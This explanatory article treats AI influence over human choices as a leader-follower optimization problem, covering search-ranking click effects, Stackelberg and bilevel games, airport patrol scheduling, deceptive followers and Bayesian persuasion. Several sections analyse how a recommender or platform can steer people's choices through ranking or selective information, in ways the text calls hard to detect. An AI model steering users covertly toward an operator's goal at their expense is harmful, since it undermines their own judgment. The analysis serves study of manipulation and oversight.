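# AI influence over human choices as a leader-follower optimization problem

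## Leader-follower problems and how influence fits them

A leader-follower problem is a decision problem in which one party, the leader, moves first and plans for the other's response. The follower sees the leader's move and then does whatever is best for itself. The model was first used in economics to describe competing companies, and it also fits an AI system that picks what a person sees while predicting what the person will do next. For example, an app that ranks items puts one at the top of the screen, the user taps something or leaves, and the operator earns money that depends on the tap. If the software orders the items by predicted taps, its calculation already includes the user's expected response.

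The order of search results strongly affects which ones people click. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this effect with a browser extension that randomly rearranged results for more than 80 people over five months, covering about 57,000 queries. On Google, moving the top result down one place cut its clicks by 42% on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the page also showed ads or shopping boxes, the combined loss reached 66%. People with settled preferences who read the whole page would have clicked the same link wherever it appeared.

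### From two companies to a bilevel problem

Heinrich von Stackelberg proposed the leader-follower model in his 1934 thesis as a change to Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model. Cournot had described two companies that sell the same good and choose their output at the same time, with a price that falls as total output rises. Von Stackelberg supposed that one company knew how the other would react and chose its own output accordingly. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2025) derives the outcomes of both models in general form.

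Suppose each unit earns a margin of 12 minus the total number of units the two companies make. If both choose at once, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one chooses first and makes *q* units, the other's best reply is to make (12 − *q*)/2. The leader can anticipate this reply, so it chooses *q* to maximize its resulting profit, *q*(6 − *q*/2), and makes 6 units. The follower then makes 3 units, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9.

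Once the follower has settled on 3 units, the leader could earn more, 20.25, by cutting back from 6 units to 4.5. But the follower chose 3 only because it expected 6, so the leader's advantage depends on sticking to its announced move. Game theorists call this commitment. Software makes commitment easy, since a deployed ranking rule works the same way until the operator changes it.

In general form the leader solves

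maximize *F*(*x*, *y*) over *x* in *X*, subject to *y* maximizing *f*(*x*, *y*) over *y* in *Y*(*x*).

Here the leader chooses a move *x* from the set *X*, and the follower chooses a response *y* from the set *Y*(*x*). The leader's payoff is *F* and the follower's is *f*. A bilevel optimization problem is one that has the solution of another optimization problem among its constraints. A Stackelberg game is one in which the leader commits to a move and the follower responds after observing it. A best response is one that gives the follower the highest payoff, given the leader's move. For the app, *x* is the ranking, *y* is the tap, *F* is the revenue, and *f* is whatever the user cares about.

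The leader is the party that moves first, whatever its rank. Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games*, point out that a recommender system moves first when it offers a list of items, whereas a chatbot's user moves first by writing a prompt. In most questions about AI influence, though, the leader is the system or its operator and the follower is a person.

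Salas also describes a reading in which the leader has only a model of the follower, and there is no real game. This reading suits AI best, because an operator can't look up what a person maximizes, and people may not maximize anything. The operator instead has a learned follower, which is a model fitted to data on people's behaviour, and optimizes against that.

The bilevel form doesn't specify which response the follower picks when several are equally good for the follower but very unequal for the leader. The usual convention, called optimistic, is that the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favour. Under the pessimistic convention, the follower picks the tied response that is worst for the leader.

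### A small game worked in full

In the game below the leader chooses a row and the follower a column. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both choose at once, the leader plays Up, because Up gives the leader 1 more than Down in either column. The follower can work this out and plays Left, which gives the follower 1 instead of the 0 from Right. The leader gets 2.

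Now suppose the leader commits to Down before the follower chooses. Down is worse for the leader than Up whatever the follower does, but committing to it changes the follower's best response. Against Down, the follower gets 1 from Right and 0 from Left, so the follower chooses Right and the leader gets 3. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) uses a similar game, in which the same kind of commitment raises the leader's payoff from 1 to 2.

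The leader can do better still by randomizing. Suppose it commits to playing Up with probability *p* and Down otherwise, and the follower knows *p* but not which action will be drawn. The follower then earns *p* on average from Left and 1 − *p* from Right, so it chooses Right whenever *p* is below one half. The leader earns 3 + *p* on average if the follower chooses Right and 1 + *p* if it chooses Left. The leader therefore wants *p* as high as possible while the follower still chooses Right.

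| Probability of Up | Follower's payoff from Left | Follower's payoff from Right | Response | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Right | 3 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Right | 3.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | tie | 3.5 or 1.5 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Left | 1.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Left | 2 |

If the leader mixes evenly and the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour, the leader earns 3.5. This is the game's Stackelberg value, the most a leader can earn by committing to a fixed strategy, possibly a random one, when the follower best-responds. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that in two-player games of this kind, a leader who can commit to a random strategy gets equilibrium payoffs at least as high as those from simultaneous play. Most of their conclusions fail with three or more players.

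If the follower breaks the tie against the leader, the leader has no best commitment. A probability of 0.49 gives the leader 3.49 and 0.499 gives 3.499, but at 0.5 the payoff drops to 1.5. Salas gives a one-variable example with the same defect. In practice this looks harmless, since the leader can stop just short of the tie and lose almost nothing. In almost all games, the leader can use this approach to get as close as it likes to the payoff it would receive if ties went its way, which is a major reason for assuming that they do.

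### Small errors in the model of the follower

Stopping just short of the point where the follower is indifferent between options works if the leader knows where that point is, but a leader that relies on a learned model of the follower has only an estimate of it.

Suppose the model puts the follower's payoff from Up and Left at 1, as in the table, but the true figure for a certain person is 1.1. Under the model, an even mix is optimal and earns the leader 3.5. The real person expects 0.55 from Left and 0.50 from Right, so they choose Left and the leader gets 1.5, which is less than the 2 it would have had with no commitment. The model gap is the difference between what a steering policy achieves on the learned follower and what it achieves on real people, and here it is 2 points. A 10% error in one number caused this gap, and a 1% error would have caused the same gap. If the model had overestimated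 the payoff instead, there would have been no gap, so the result of playing exactly the optimum depends on the direction of the model's error.

Playing Up with probability 0.45 fixes this at a small loss to the leader, who earns 3.45, 0.05 below the ideal. The follower now strictly prefers Right, and would do so until its true payoff from Up and Left exceeded about 1.22. *Bilevel Learning*, by Grazzi, Pontil and colleagues, describes a compromise between the two tie-breaking conventions that weights the favourable outcome by a number between 0 and 1. If that weight is the chance of a favourable tie, the even mix gives the leader a higher expected payoff than the 0.45 mix only when the chance exceeds 97.5%.

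This fragility extends beyond the example. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) drew both players' payoffs at random and studied the leader's best commitment. With probability one, there is a single best commitment. Either the leader plays one action for certain and the follower's best response is unique, or the leader randomizes and the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. When the leader's payoffs range widely, the best commitment is unlikely to be a randomized one where that other response lowers the leader's payoff only slightly.

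It is less clear how far this carries over to an app. Payoffs in a real application are not random draws, and the theorem gives less cause for worry where the best policy involves no randomizing. The problem does not arise in games where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. A large population also makes the drop in payoff less abrupt. If users' true payoffs scatter evenly around the model's estimate, an even mix sends about half of them Left and half Right, for an average of 2.5. If the scatter is small, that is still well below what the safer commitment earns.

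A fitted model is one source of trouble. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) lists others: the follower may misjudge the leader's strategy or fail to find the best response. The paper proposes that the leader plan for all of these at once by treating every response within some margin δ of the best as possible and preparing for the one that is worst for the leader. In the small game, for margins up to 1, this means playing Up with probability (1 − δ)/2, which guarantees 3.5 − δ/2. A margin of 0.1 gives the 0.45 above. Gan and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, the guaranteed payoff approaches the Stackelberg value smoothly as the margin shrinks. A leader whose model is slightly wrong therefore loses only a little, provided it plans for the error.

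### What NP-hardness means for a leader

A game with four cells is easy to solve by hand. For large bilevel problems, the main theoretical warning is that many are NP-hard, a term that people can easily take to mean more than it does.

Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that fast algorithms can solve. The class NP contains those for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. No fast algorithm can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem unless P equals NP.

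Whether P equals NP is still an open question. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, called VP ≠ VNP. Theorists had regarded this counterpart as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). The result concerns circuits that only add and multiply (Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP*, 2026), and it does not change what is known about the complexity of bilevel problems.

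Even simple leader-follower problems can be computationally hard. In *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, Sugishita and Carvalho (2025) took the simplest family, in which every payoff and constraint is linear, and let the leader control a single number between 0 and 1. They showed that deciding whether the leader can reach a given payoff is still NP-complete. Their proof starts from satisfiability, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. They construct a follower whose best response extracts the base-3 digits of the leader's number. As that number goes from 0 to 1, the follower's responses run through every combination of true and false, and the leader reaches its target only at a number whose combination satisfies the formula. All the difficulty therefore comes from the follower's response. *On the Computational Complexity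 of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming* (2026) shows that if moves must be whole numbers, the problem rises to a class that theorists believe is harder than NP.

These hardness results describe the worst case. An NP-hard family may contain many easy problems, and the proof doesn't show whether a given platform faces an easy or a hard one. Linear bilevel problems are easy when the follower has a small, fixed number of variables or constraints, and so is finding the best one-shot commitment in a game written out as a table. The hardness results also concern finding the exact optimum. For their one-dial problem, Sugishita and Carvalho give a fast algorithm that finds a locally optimal solution, which no small adjustment improves.

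Machine-learning researchers rely even more on approximation. Grazzi and colleagues describe methods that handle bilevel problems with millions of variables by approximating the follower's response and following its slope. Most of these methods assume that the follower has exactly one best response to each of the leader's moves, and many leave out constraints on what the follower can do.

Some hardness results apply even to near-optimal solutions. Gan and colleagues showed that planning for a follower with a fixed margin of error is NP-hard to approximate with an algorithm that stays fast as the permitted approximation error shrinks. They also give a slower approximation method, whose running time grows somewhat faster than any fixed power of the input size. For games in table form, the ordinary optimum is therefore easy to compute but fragile, while the robust optimum is hard to compute.

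None of this protects users much. A ranking that raises clicks on a sponsored item by 10% has changed what people do, whether or not there is a better ranking that nobody can find.

### What else can limit a leader

A leader is limited by its knowledge of the follower as well as by computation. The leader who lost 2 points in the small game did the arithmetic correctly but used the wrong value for one payoff, so a faster computer would not have prevented the loss.

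Better data about a person can be hard to get when the person is learning too. Donahue and colleagues studied repeated play in which both sides learn their own payoffs from noisy experience. They proved that, in the worst case, at least one side falls short of its payoff in the Stackelberg outcome by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They also found algorithms whose average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero when measured against a weaker benchmark that allows for small errors by the other side.

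Constraints limit even a leader with perfect knowledge and unlimited computing power. In the bilevel form, they shrink the set *X* of permitted moves. If a rule forbids the leader in the small game to randomize, it can earn at most 3. If auditors require it to play Up at least 60% of the time, the follower always goes Left, and the leader earns at most 2, which is what it earned without commitment. A budget also shrinks *X* by excluding moves the leader can't afford.

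Competition can also limit a firm's influence over its users, even without a rule. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) models firms whose users adapt to the firms' algorithms. In the model, a monopoly has the most influence, especially when it can tailor decisions to each user. Two firms that offer perfect substitutes can have none.

What would help a leader depends on which limit is holding it back. More computing power and better algorithms ease limits on computation, and more data about users eases limits on what the leader knows about them. None of these changes a limit set by a budget or an audit rule.

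### Steering and its baseline

Influence, or steering, means changing a person's choices toward the leader's goal, measured against a stated baseline. The baseline is what the person would have chosen or preferred without the leader's optimization. This definition separates influence from good prediction. An app that lists first exactly what the user came for gets the tap, but may not have changed the user's choice.

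Hardt and colleagues draw the same line between learning and steering. A platform that wants accurate predictions can fit its model to the behaviour it already observes, which is learning. It can also push people toward behaviour that is easier to predict, for instance by rewarding video makers for consistency. The authors define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in people's data by switching to another available action:

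*P* = max over actions *a* of the average, over people *u*, of the expected distance between *z*(*u*) and *z*ₐ(*u*).

Here *z*(*u*) is the person's current data and *z*ₐ(*u*) is the data they would have produced under action *a*. They proved that *P* limits how much more a firm can gain by planning for people's reactions than by fitting past data. Because *P* is a maximum, an experiment with any one action gives a lower bound on it, as in the Google study. *P* measures how far people move but not in which direction, so a large *P* shows that a firm could steer people but not that it has done so.

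The meaning of the number depends on the baseline. In the search experiment, the baseline was Google's default ranking, which is itself heavily optimized. The 42% is therefore the effect of one ranking compared with another. How people would have chosen with no ranking is a separate and much harder question, because nobody searches the web without one.

Treating the person's state before the interaction as the baseline, and every later change as steering, counts too much as steering. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains that people change anyway, and that many of the changes are welcome, as when a news recommender keeps a reader informed. The paper also discusses estimating "natural shifts", the way a person's preferences would have moved with no recommender present. This is a better baseline in principle, but nobody can observe how those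 preferences would have moved, so the estimate relies on another fitted model, which can also be wrong.

*F* and *f* do not indicate whether influence is good or bad. In simultaneous play, the follower in the small game goes Left and earns 1. If the leader commits to Down, the follower switches to Right and still earns 1, while the leader gains a point. If the leader instead commits to playing Up 45% of the time, the follower also switches to Right but earns only 0.55. Both commitments count as steering relative to simultaneous play, but only the second lowers the follower's payoff.

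Protective uses have the same form. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) makes a regulator the leader and an AI company the follower. Carroll and colleagues mention organ-donor forms, where the default greatly changes how many people register because switching takes effort. Many would call that influence beneficial, though it arguably bypasses the person's own deliberation. To sort such cases, Carroll and colleagues look at incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A bilevel problem captures the incentive, since the leader's payoff depends on what the follower does. It leaves out intent and covertness, and it includes harm only to the extent that *f* describes what is good for the person.

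## Security patrols planned against human attackers

In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using leader-follower optimization to decide where to set up vehicle checkpoints, and in November they extended it to dog patrols in the terminals. They had too few officers to watch every road and terminal at once, and an attacker could study their habits before choosing a target. They had previously alternated checkpoints, so one that was active one day would be inactive the next, which made the schedule easy to learn.

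ARMOR, short for Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes, was among the first deployed systems to optimize against a model of human choice. In *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, Pita, Jain and colleagues treat the police as the leader and the attacker as the follower. The attacker knows how often the police cover each place, but not where they will be on a given day.

### One linear program per target

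Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 how to compute the leader's best commitment quickly when there is one follower with known payoffs. Their method avoids the jumps in the leader's payoff, which occur where the follower switches actions, by fixing the follower's action in advance:

1. Choose one follower action, *j*.
2. Find the probabilities *xᵢ* for the leader's actions that maximize Σᵢ *xᵢF*(*i*, *j*), subject to Σᵢ *xᵢf*(*i*, *j*) ≥ Σᵢ *xᵢf*(*i*, *k*) for every other follower action *k*. The constraint ensures that *j* really is a best response.
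3. Repeat for every follower action, drop any action that no probabilities can make a best response, and keep the solution that pays the leader most.

Every expression in step 2 is linear in the probabilities, so each round is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of variables.

Take an invented airport with two terminals and one dog team.

| Attack on | Attacker's payoff | Police payoff |
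|---|---|---|
| Terminal A, unguarded | 6 | −6 |
| Terminal B, unguarded | 3 | −3 |
| Either terminal, guarded | −3 | 0 |

If the police guard A with probability *c* and B otherwise, the attacker's expected payoff is 6 − 9*c* from attacking A and 6*c* − 3 from attacking B. The first program covers an attack on A, which requires *c* to be at most 0.6, and the lowest expected loss for the police is 2.4. The second covers an attack on B, which requires *c* to be at least 0.6, and the lowest expected loss is 1.8. The police therefore guard A slightly more than 60% of the time and expect the attacker to choose B. Without a patrol, the attacker would have chosen A, so the patrol steers the attacker in the sense defined earlier.

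### Several types of attacker

The airport police did not know who might attack. Smugglers, amateurs and well-financed terrorists value targets differently, so ARMOR used a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which the leader knows how likely each type of follower is but not which one it faces. The leader must choose one set of patrol probabilities to use against all the types. Each type has its own best response, so the method above needs a linear program for every combination of the types' responses.

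In ARMOR's largest game, the police had 784 possible dog deployments. Each attacker type had eight actions, one for each of seven terminals and one for staying away. The police specified four types, which makes 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations of attacker actions, and each additional type multiplies that number by eight. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the problem is NP-hard when the number of types can grow.

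Robert Jeroslow proved in 1985 that linear bilevel problems are NP-hard, and *Computational Difficulties of Bilevel Linear Programming* (Ben-Ayed and Blair, 1988) gave a simpler proof based on the knapsack problem. The knapsack problem is to choose numbers from a set of whole numbers so that their total is as large as possible without exceeding a limit. It is NP-hard because each number must be either included or left out, and a linear program can't express that condition.

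Ben-Ayed and Blair constructed a linear bilevel problem in which the leader picks a fraction from 0 to 1 for each number in a knapsack problem. The follower maximizes a simple sum, and its solution gives the distance from each fraction to the nearest whole number. A large penalty on the total of these distances makes it best for the leader to choose only zeros and ones, so a fast method for linear bilevel problems would also solve the knapsack problem. Ben-Ayed and Blair also found that two published algorithms could miss the best solution. On an example with three variables, the better known algorithm stopped and reported that no solution had a value of 2 or more, although one had a value of 2.5.

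A patrol game with one attacker type avoids this difficulty because its table lists all the attacker's options. In a general linear problem, a short list of constraints can leave the follower with an enormous number of possible responses. Sugishita and Carvalho note that such problems stay NP-hard even when the two sides' interests are exactly opposed.

ARMOR computed exact answers anyway, using a program called DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver). DOBSS assigns a yes-or-no variable to each action of each attacker type (32 variables in the largest game) and adds constraints that allow a "yes" only for a best response. Standard integer-programming software then searches the combinations without trying all of them. In tests on a week of dog patrols, DOBSS solved the game with four types within 80 seconds, while the older method of solving separate linear programs could handle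 only two types within the 20-minute limit. NP-hardness would have mattered if the police had wanted to model dozens of types.

### Evidence from the airport

Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR's patrols with patrols that chose every option equally often. On one Friday, the police scored 1.37 with three dog teams placed by ARMOR and −1.47 with six teams placed uniformly. These scores use the game's own payoffs and assume that attackers respond perfectly. If the model is right, weighting patrols by the value of the targets helps a lot, but the comparison doesn't measure the gap between the model and reality.

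Another test varied the mix of two attacker types. The best checkpoint probabilities barely changed as the share of one type went from 10% to 90%, so an error in the mix would have done little harm. The test didn't cover errors in the payoffs, which could matter more.

The police made several arrests at checkpoints that ARMOR had scheduled, typically of people trying to bring weapons in by car. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment and that the arrests may not have resulted from the schedule. Officers could force or forbid a checkpoint when they had specific intelligence, but the software warned them if an override went strongly against the plan, since frequent overrides would undo the optimal mix.

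### Attackers who do not maximize

ARMOR and similar early systems assumed perfectly rational attackers, an assumption that Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategies Against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, warn could make them less effective against people. The best-known alternative is quantal response, in which a person chooses better options more often, but not always. The probability of choosing option *j* is

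*qⱼ* = exp(*λUⱼ*) / Σₖ exp(*λUₖ*),

where *Uⱼ* is the expected payoff from option *j* and *λ* measures how sensitive the person is to payoffs. If *λ* is 0, every option is equally likely. As *λ* grows, the person comes closer to always choosing the best one. If one of two options is better by 1.2, a person with *λ* = 0.5 chooses it 65% of the time, and a person with *λ* = 5 does so more than 99% of the time. Researchers estimate *λ* from choices that people have made.

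In the two-terminal example, the plan designed for a rational attacker leaves A and B almost equally attractive. Attackers with *λ* = 0.5 then split about evenly between them, and the police lose 2.1 on average instead of the 1.8 they expected. If the police know *λ*, their best plan is to guard A about 68% of the time, which cuts the loss to 2.0. Knowing *λ* removes only a third of the extra loss because these attackers are harder to steer, however well the police understand them.

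In an earlier paper with a nearly identical title, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues developed fast patrol-planning algorithms based on quantal response and on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. They tested the algorithms in an experiment with human subjects, which they described as the most comprehensive of its kind to date.

MATCH, a rival to quantal response, limits how much the defender can lose when an attacker strays from the best target, without modelling the attacker. Nguyen, Pita and colleagues reported that MATCH significantly outperformed quantal response even when the modellers had plenty of data on human subjects. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) responded with a better attacker model, subjective utility quantal response, and patrols based on it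 improved on MATCH. The model keeps the formula above but replaces the expected payoff with a weighted sum of the reward, the penalty and the chance of meeting a guard. The weights come from data, so the model can represent a person who cares more about guards than the expected payoff justifies.

PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, later used the same kind of model to plan ranger patrols against poachers. *Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Brero and colleagues, 2026) lists wildlife patrols and the Los Angeles airport among the real deployments of security games. Poaching suits a fitted model better than terrorism does, because poachers strike often and rangers can record where. But those records show how poachers responded to past patrols, and may be of little use for predicting their response to a patrol unlike any the rangers have tried.

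Two experiments in computer security show how far people depart from the rational model. In *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior in an Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, Gutierrez, Černý and colleagues paid 304 people to attack a network for 50 rounds while avoiding decoys. A successful attack earned participants 10 to 20 points, and hitting a decoy lost them 5 to 20. They received $1 plus up to $3.25 depending on their score. Each person faced one of three automated defenders.

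| Defender | Participants | Average score | Best achievable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same decoys every round | 101 | 612 | 750 |
| Fixed random mix from game theory | 103 | 248 | about 447 (expected) |
| Learning algorithm that adapts each round | 100 | 173 | not given |

Against the game-theoretic defender, people earned little more than half of what a rational attacker would expect. Against the adaptive defender, they earned 30% less than that, even though it had no model of an opponent. It balanced reusing decoy positions that had caught attackers with trying positions it had rarely used. None of the defenders used a model fitted to human behavior, so the experiment doesn't show how well one would have done.

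In the other experiment, the rational model erred in the opposite direction. Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*, had people choose which of six computers to attack, two of them monitored, in four rounds of 25 attempts. The screen showed each computer's reward, penalty and chance of being monitored. After choosing, people were sometimes warned, in some cases falsely, that the computer was monitored. The defence sent just enough false warnings that attacking after a warning was worth zero on average, the same as withdrawing. For a computer with a reward of 8, a penalty of 5 and a 51% chance of monitoring, this meant sending a false warning 65% of the time when it was not monitored.

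The theory assumes that an attacker who is indifferent between attacking and withdrawing will withdraw. Warnings reduced attacks, but by less than the theory predicted. A cognitive model in which people judge a choice by remembering similar past ones reproduced the attackers' decisions accurately.

The two results probably differ partly because the participants had different information. Gutierrez and colleagues' participants had to learn the defender's habits from their own wins and losses, which is hard. Cranford and colleagues' participants could see the odds, and the defence relied on how they would break a tie.

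### Attackers who pretend

A leader who learns by watching responses gives the follower a reason to fake them. Suppose the police in the two-terminal example don't know the attacker's payoffs, so they try different patrols and see which terminal the attacker picks. The attacker dislikes being caught but acts as if it doesn't mind. From its choices, the police infer payoffs of 6(1 − *c*) from A and 3*c* from B, which are equal when *c* is two thirds. They therefore guard A two thirds of the time, and the attacker goes to B. Its true payoff there is 1, up from 0.6, and the police lose 2 instead of 1.8.

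The attacker's pretence makes the game look zero-sum, as if the attacker's gain always equals the police's loss. Jiarui Gan and co-authors proved in 2019 that this is the best deception in security games generally. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2021) extended the analysis to any game in table form. The paper contains a proof that a follower can steer the leader to any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin value, which is the most the leader could guarantee itself while knowing nothing about the follower. In the worst case, the leader gets only that value and gains nothing from what it learns.

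The simplest way to do this is by threat. The follower picks the commitment it wants the leader to make and responds to it as planned, but answers every other commitment with whatever hurts the leader most. A careful leader might notice that no consistent set of preferences would produce this behaviour. Birmpas and colleagues proved that fake payoffs with the same effect always exist and gave a fast algorithm for finding them, so a check for consistency would not expose the deception.

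A follower can gain a lot by misrepresenting its payoffs. In one example, the follower can either take part or walk away with a sure payoff. If it takes part, the leader randomly picks which side gets 1 and which gets 0, using odds the leader sets. When walking away is worth 0.1, the leader gets 0.9 on average and the follower gets 0.1. If the follower acts as if walking away were worth 0.9, it gets 0.9 on average and the leader gets 0.1. A buyer uses the same tactic when pretending to have a better offer elsewhere.

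A second 2019 paper by Gan and co-authors proposed a defence in which the leader commits in advance to a strategy for each set of preferences the follower might display. This works when the list of possible preferences is short, but writing down a strategy for every case is much harder when the follower can imitate any payoffs.

The deception also requires the follower to know the leader's payoffs. The theory counts only the final outcome, but an attacker in the two-terminal game would sometimes have to strike A when it preferred B, and might be caught before the police had finished learning. Pretending is much easier for users of a recommender system, who only have to click on different things.

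## Choosing what a person gets to learn: Bayesian persuasion

The airport police steered attackers by changing the odds of capture. A leader can also steer people without changing their payoffs, by controlling what they learn before they choose. An online shop does this when it picks which reviews to show first. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) built the standard model of this kind of influence in *Bayesian Persuasion*. They asked whether it can work on someone who reasons perfectly and knows what the leader wants.

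In the model, some fact about the world matters to both sides. They share a prior, meaning the probabilities they assign to the possible states of the world before any evidence arrives. The game has four steps:

1. The leader commits to a signalling rule *π*, which gives the probability *π*(*s* | *ω*) of sending signal *s* in state *ω*.
2. Chance settles the state, and the rule produces a signal.
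3. The follower, who knows the rule, sees the signal and updates by Bayes' rule. The new probability of each state, called the posterior, is proportional to the prior probability times *π*(*s* | *ω*).
4. The follower takes the action with the highest expected payoff, and ties go the leader's way.

This is a Stackelberg game in which the leader's move is the rule itself.

### The prosecutor and the judge

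In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the leader is a prosecutor and the follower is a judge. Both initially believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for any conviction. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must report the full result honestly.

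The prosecutor's best investigation always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so it incriminates 30 of each. A defendant with an incriminating result is therefore equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge convicts. The judge knows the other 40 defendants are innocent and acquits them.

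| Investigation | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% |
| Complete | 30% | 100% |
| Best for the prosecutor | 60% | 70% |

The judge convicts twice as many people as are guilty, and is right no more often than a judge who acquits everyone without looking at the evidence. Whether the investigation harms the judge depends on what we compare it with. The judge is no worse off than with no investigation, but gets 30 verdicts in every 100 wrong that a complete investigation would have made right.

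### Finding the best rule from a graph

Bayes' rule puts just one restriction on the leader: the posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to the prior. In the example, 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that any set of posteriors with the right average is achievable. If the leader wants signal *s* to occur with probability *τ*(*s*) and to produce the posterior *μₛ*, the rule is

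*π*(*s* | *ω*) = *μₛ*(*ω*) *τ*(*s*) / *μ*₀(*ω*),

where *μ*₀ is the prior. The leader can therefore choose the follower's beliefs first and work out the signals afterwards.

The leader can find the best beliefs to induce by plotting its expected payoff against the follower's belief. For the prosecutor, the graph is flat at 0 up to a belief of 0.5, where it jumps to 1. If the leader splits the follower's belief between two points on the graph, its average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining them. The best split therefore uses the line that is highest at the prior. Here that line runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), and its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6. Its ends give the two posteriors, 0 and 0.5, and the formula gives the innocent defendant's probability of an incriminating result as 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, or 3/7.

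Doing this for every possible prior traces out the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph, so economists call the method concavification. The leader does best by revealing nothing if the graph is concave and everything if it is convex. When the follower has a finite list of actions, as an app user usually does, the leader can almost always gain from persuasion if there is some information it would want to share.

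### Influence in the open

The judge in the example is "fully aware" that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximize convictions. Knowing this doesn't help the judge, because after an incriminating result the defendant really is as likely to be guilty as not. The judge wouldn't reach the correct verdict more often by ignoring the evidence.

A platform could therefore publish its ranking rule in full, and every user could understand it, without the platform losing any influence. Requiring the leader to disclose the underlying evidence can reduce its influence, because this takes away some of the leader's moves, which publishing the rule does not. If a law required the prosecutor to run every available test, for example, convictions would fall to 30%.

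This kind of steering is also hard to detect, because it involves no false statements and no single case looks wrong. An inspector would have to compare the conviction rate with a baseline, and the measured effect depends on the baseline. It is 60 percentage points compared with no investigation, but 30 compared with a complete one.

Lying is easier to detect. Rubinstein (2015), in *Honest signaling in zero-sum games is hard; and lying is even harder!*, studied a leader who announces one rule and secretly uses another, like a mechanic who promises to report every fault but always calls the car excellent. If a prosecutor announced the best rule but then reported an incriminating result for every defendant, a trusting judge would convict them all. But the announced rule produces incriminating results in only 60% of cases, so ten in a row would occur just 0.6% of the time. A prosecutor gains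 by lying only if the rate rises above 60%, so a judge who counts results will eventually notice the lie, even without learning who was guilty, but will find no such discrepancy if the prosecutor follows the announced rule.

The model requires the leader to commit to the rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow give realistic examples of such commitment: US prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, schools set grading policies in advance, and medical researchers register trials before enrolling anyone. They also prove that a leader who can commit does at least as well as in any other communication game with the same payoffs, provided the follower understands the game. A prosecutor whose commitment is weaker can therefore achieve a conviction rate of at most 60%, unless the judge is fooled.

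### A judge who under-reacts

Real people often revise their beliefs by less than Bayes' rule requires. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) review several formulas for such behaviour, which they use to make language models imitate different kinds of listener. In the simplest, the person's new belief is

*χ* × prior + (1 − *χ*) × Bayesian posterior.

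A judge with *χ* = 0.2 moves 80% of the way from the prior to the Bayesian posterior. After the original incriminating result, this judge's belief is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.46, which is below the 0.5 needed to convict, so the judge never convicts. A prosecutor who planned for a Bayesian judge expected a 60% conviction rate and gets no convictions, a model gap of 60 points. The plan fails because the optimal rule, as in the small game at the start, left the Bayesian judge exactly indifferent.

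The prosecutor can make the rule work again by making the incriminating result stronger evidence of guilt. The judge convicts if 0.06 + 0.8*p* is at least 0.5, where *p* is the Bayesian posterior, so *p* must be at least 0.55. The incriminating result can then occur in up to 0.3/0.55, or about 54.5%, of cases. Innocent defendants now receive it about 35% of the time instead of 43%.

| How far the judge moves toward the Bayesian posterior | Bayesian posterior needed | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
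|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 60% | 70% |
| 80% | 0.55 | 54.5% | 75.5% |
| 50% | 0.70 | 42.9% | 87.1% |
| 29% | 1.00 | 30% | 100% |

A judge who under-reacts more to evidence reaches more correct verdicts, because the prosecutor has to supply better evidence. This holds until the judge's beliefs move only about 29% as far as Bayes' rule requires. Below that point, the judge would not convict even with proof of guilt.

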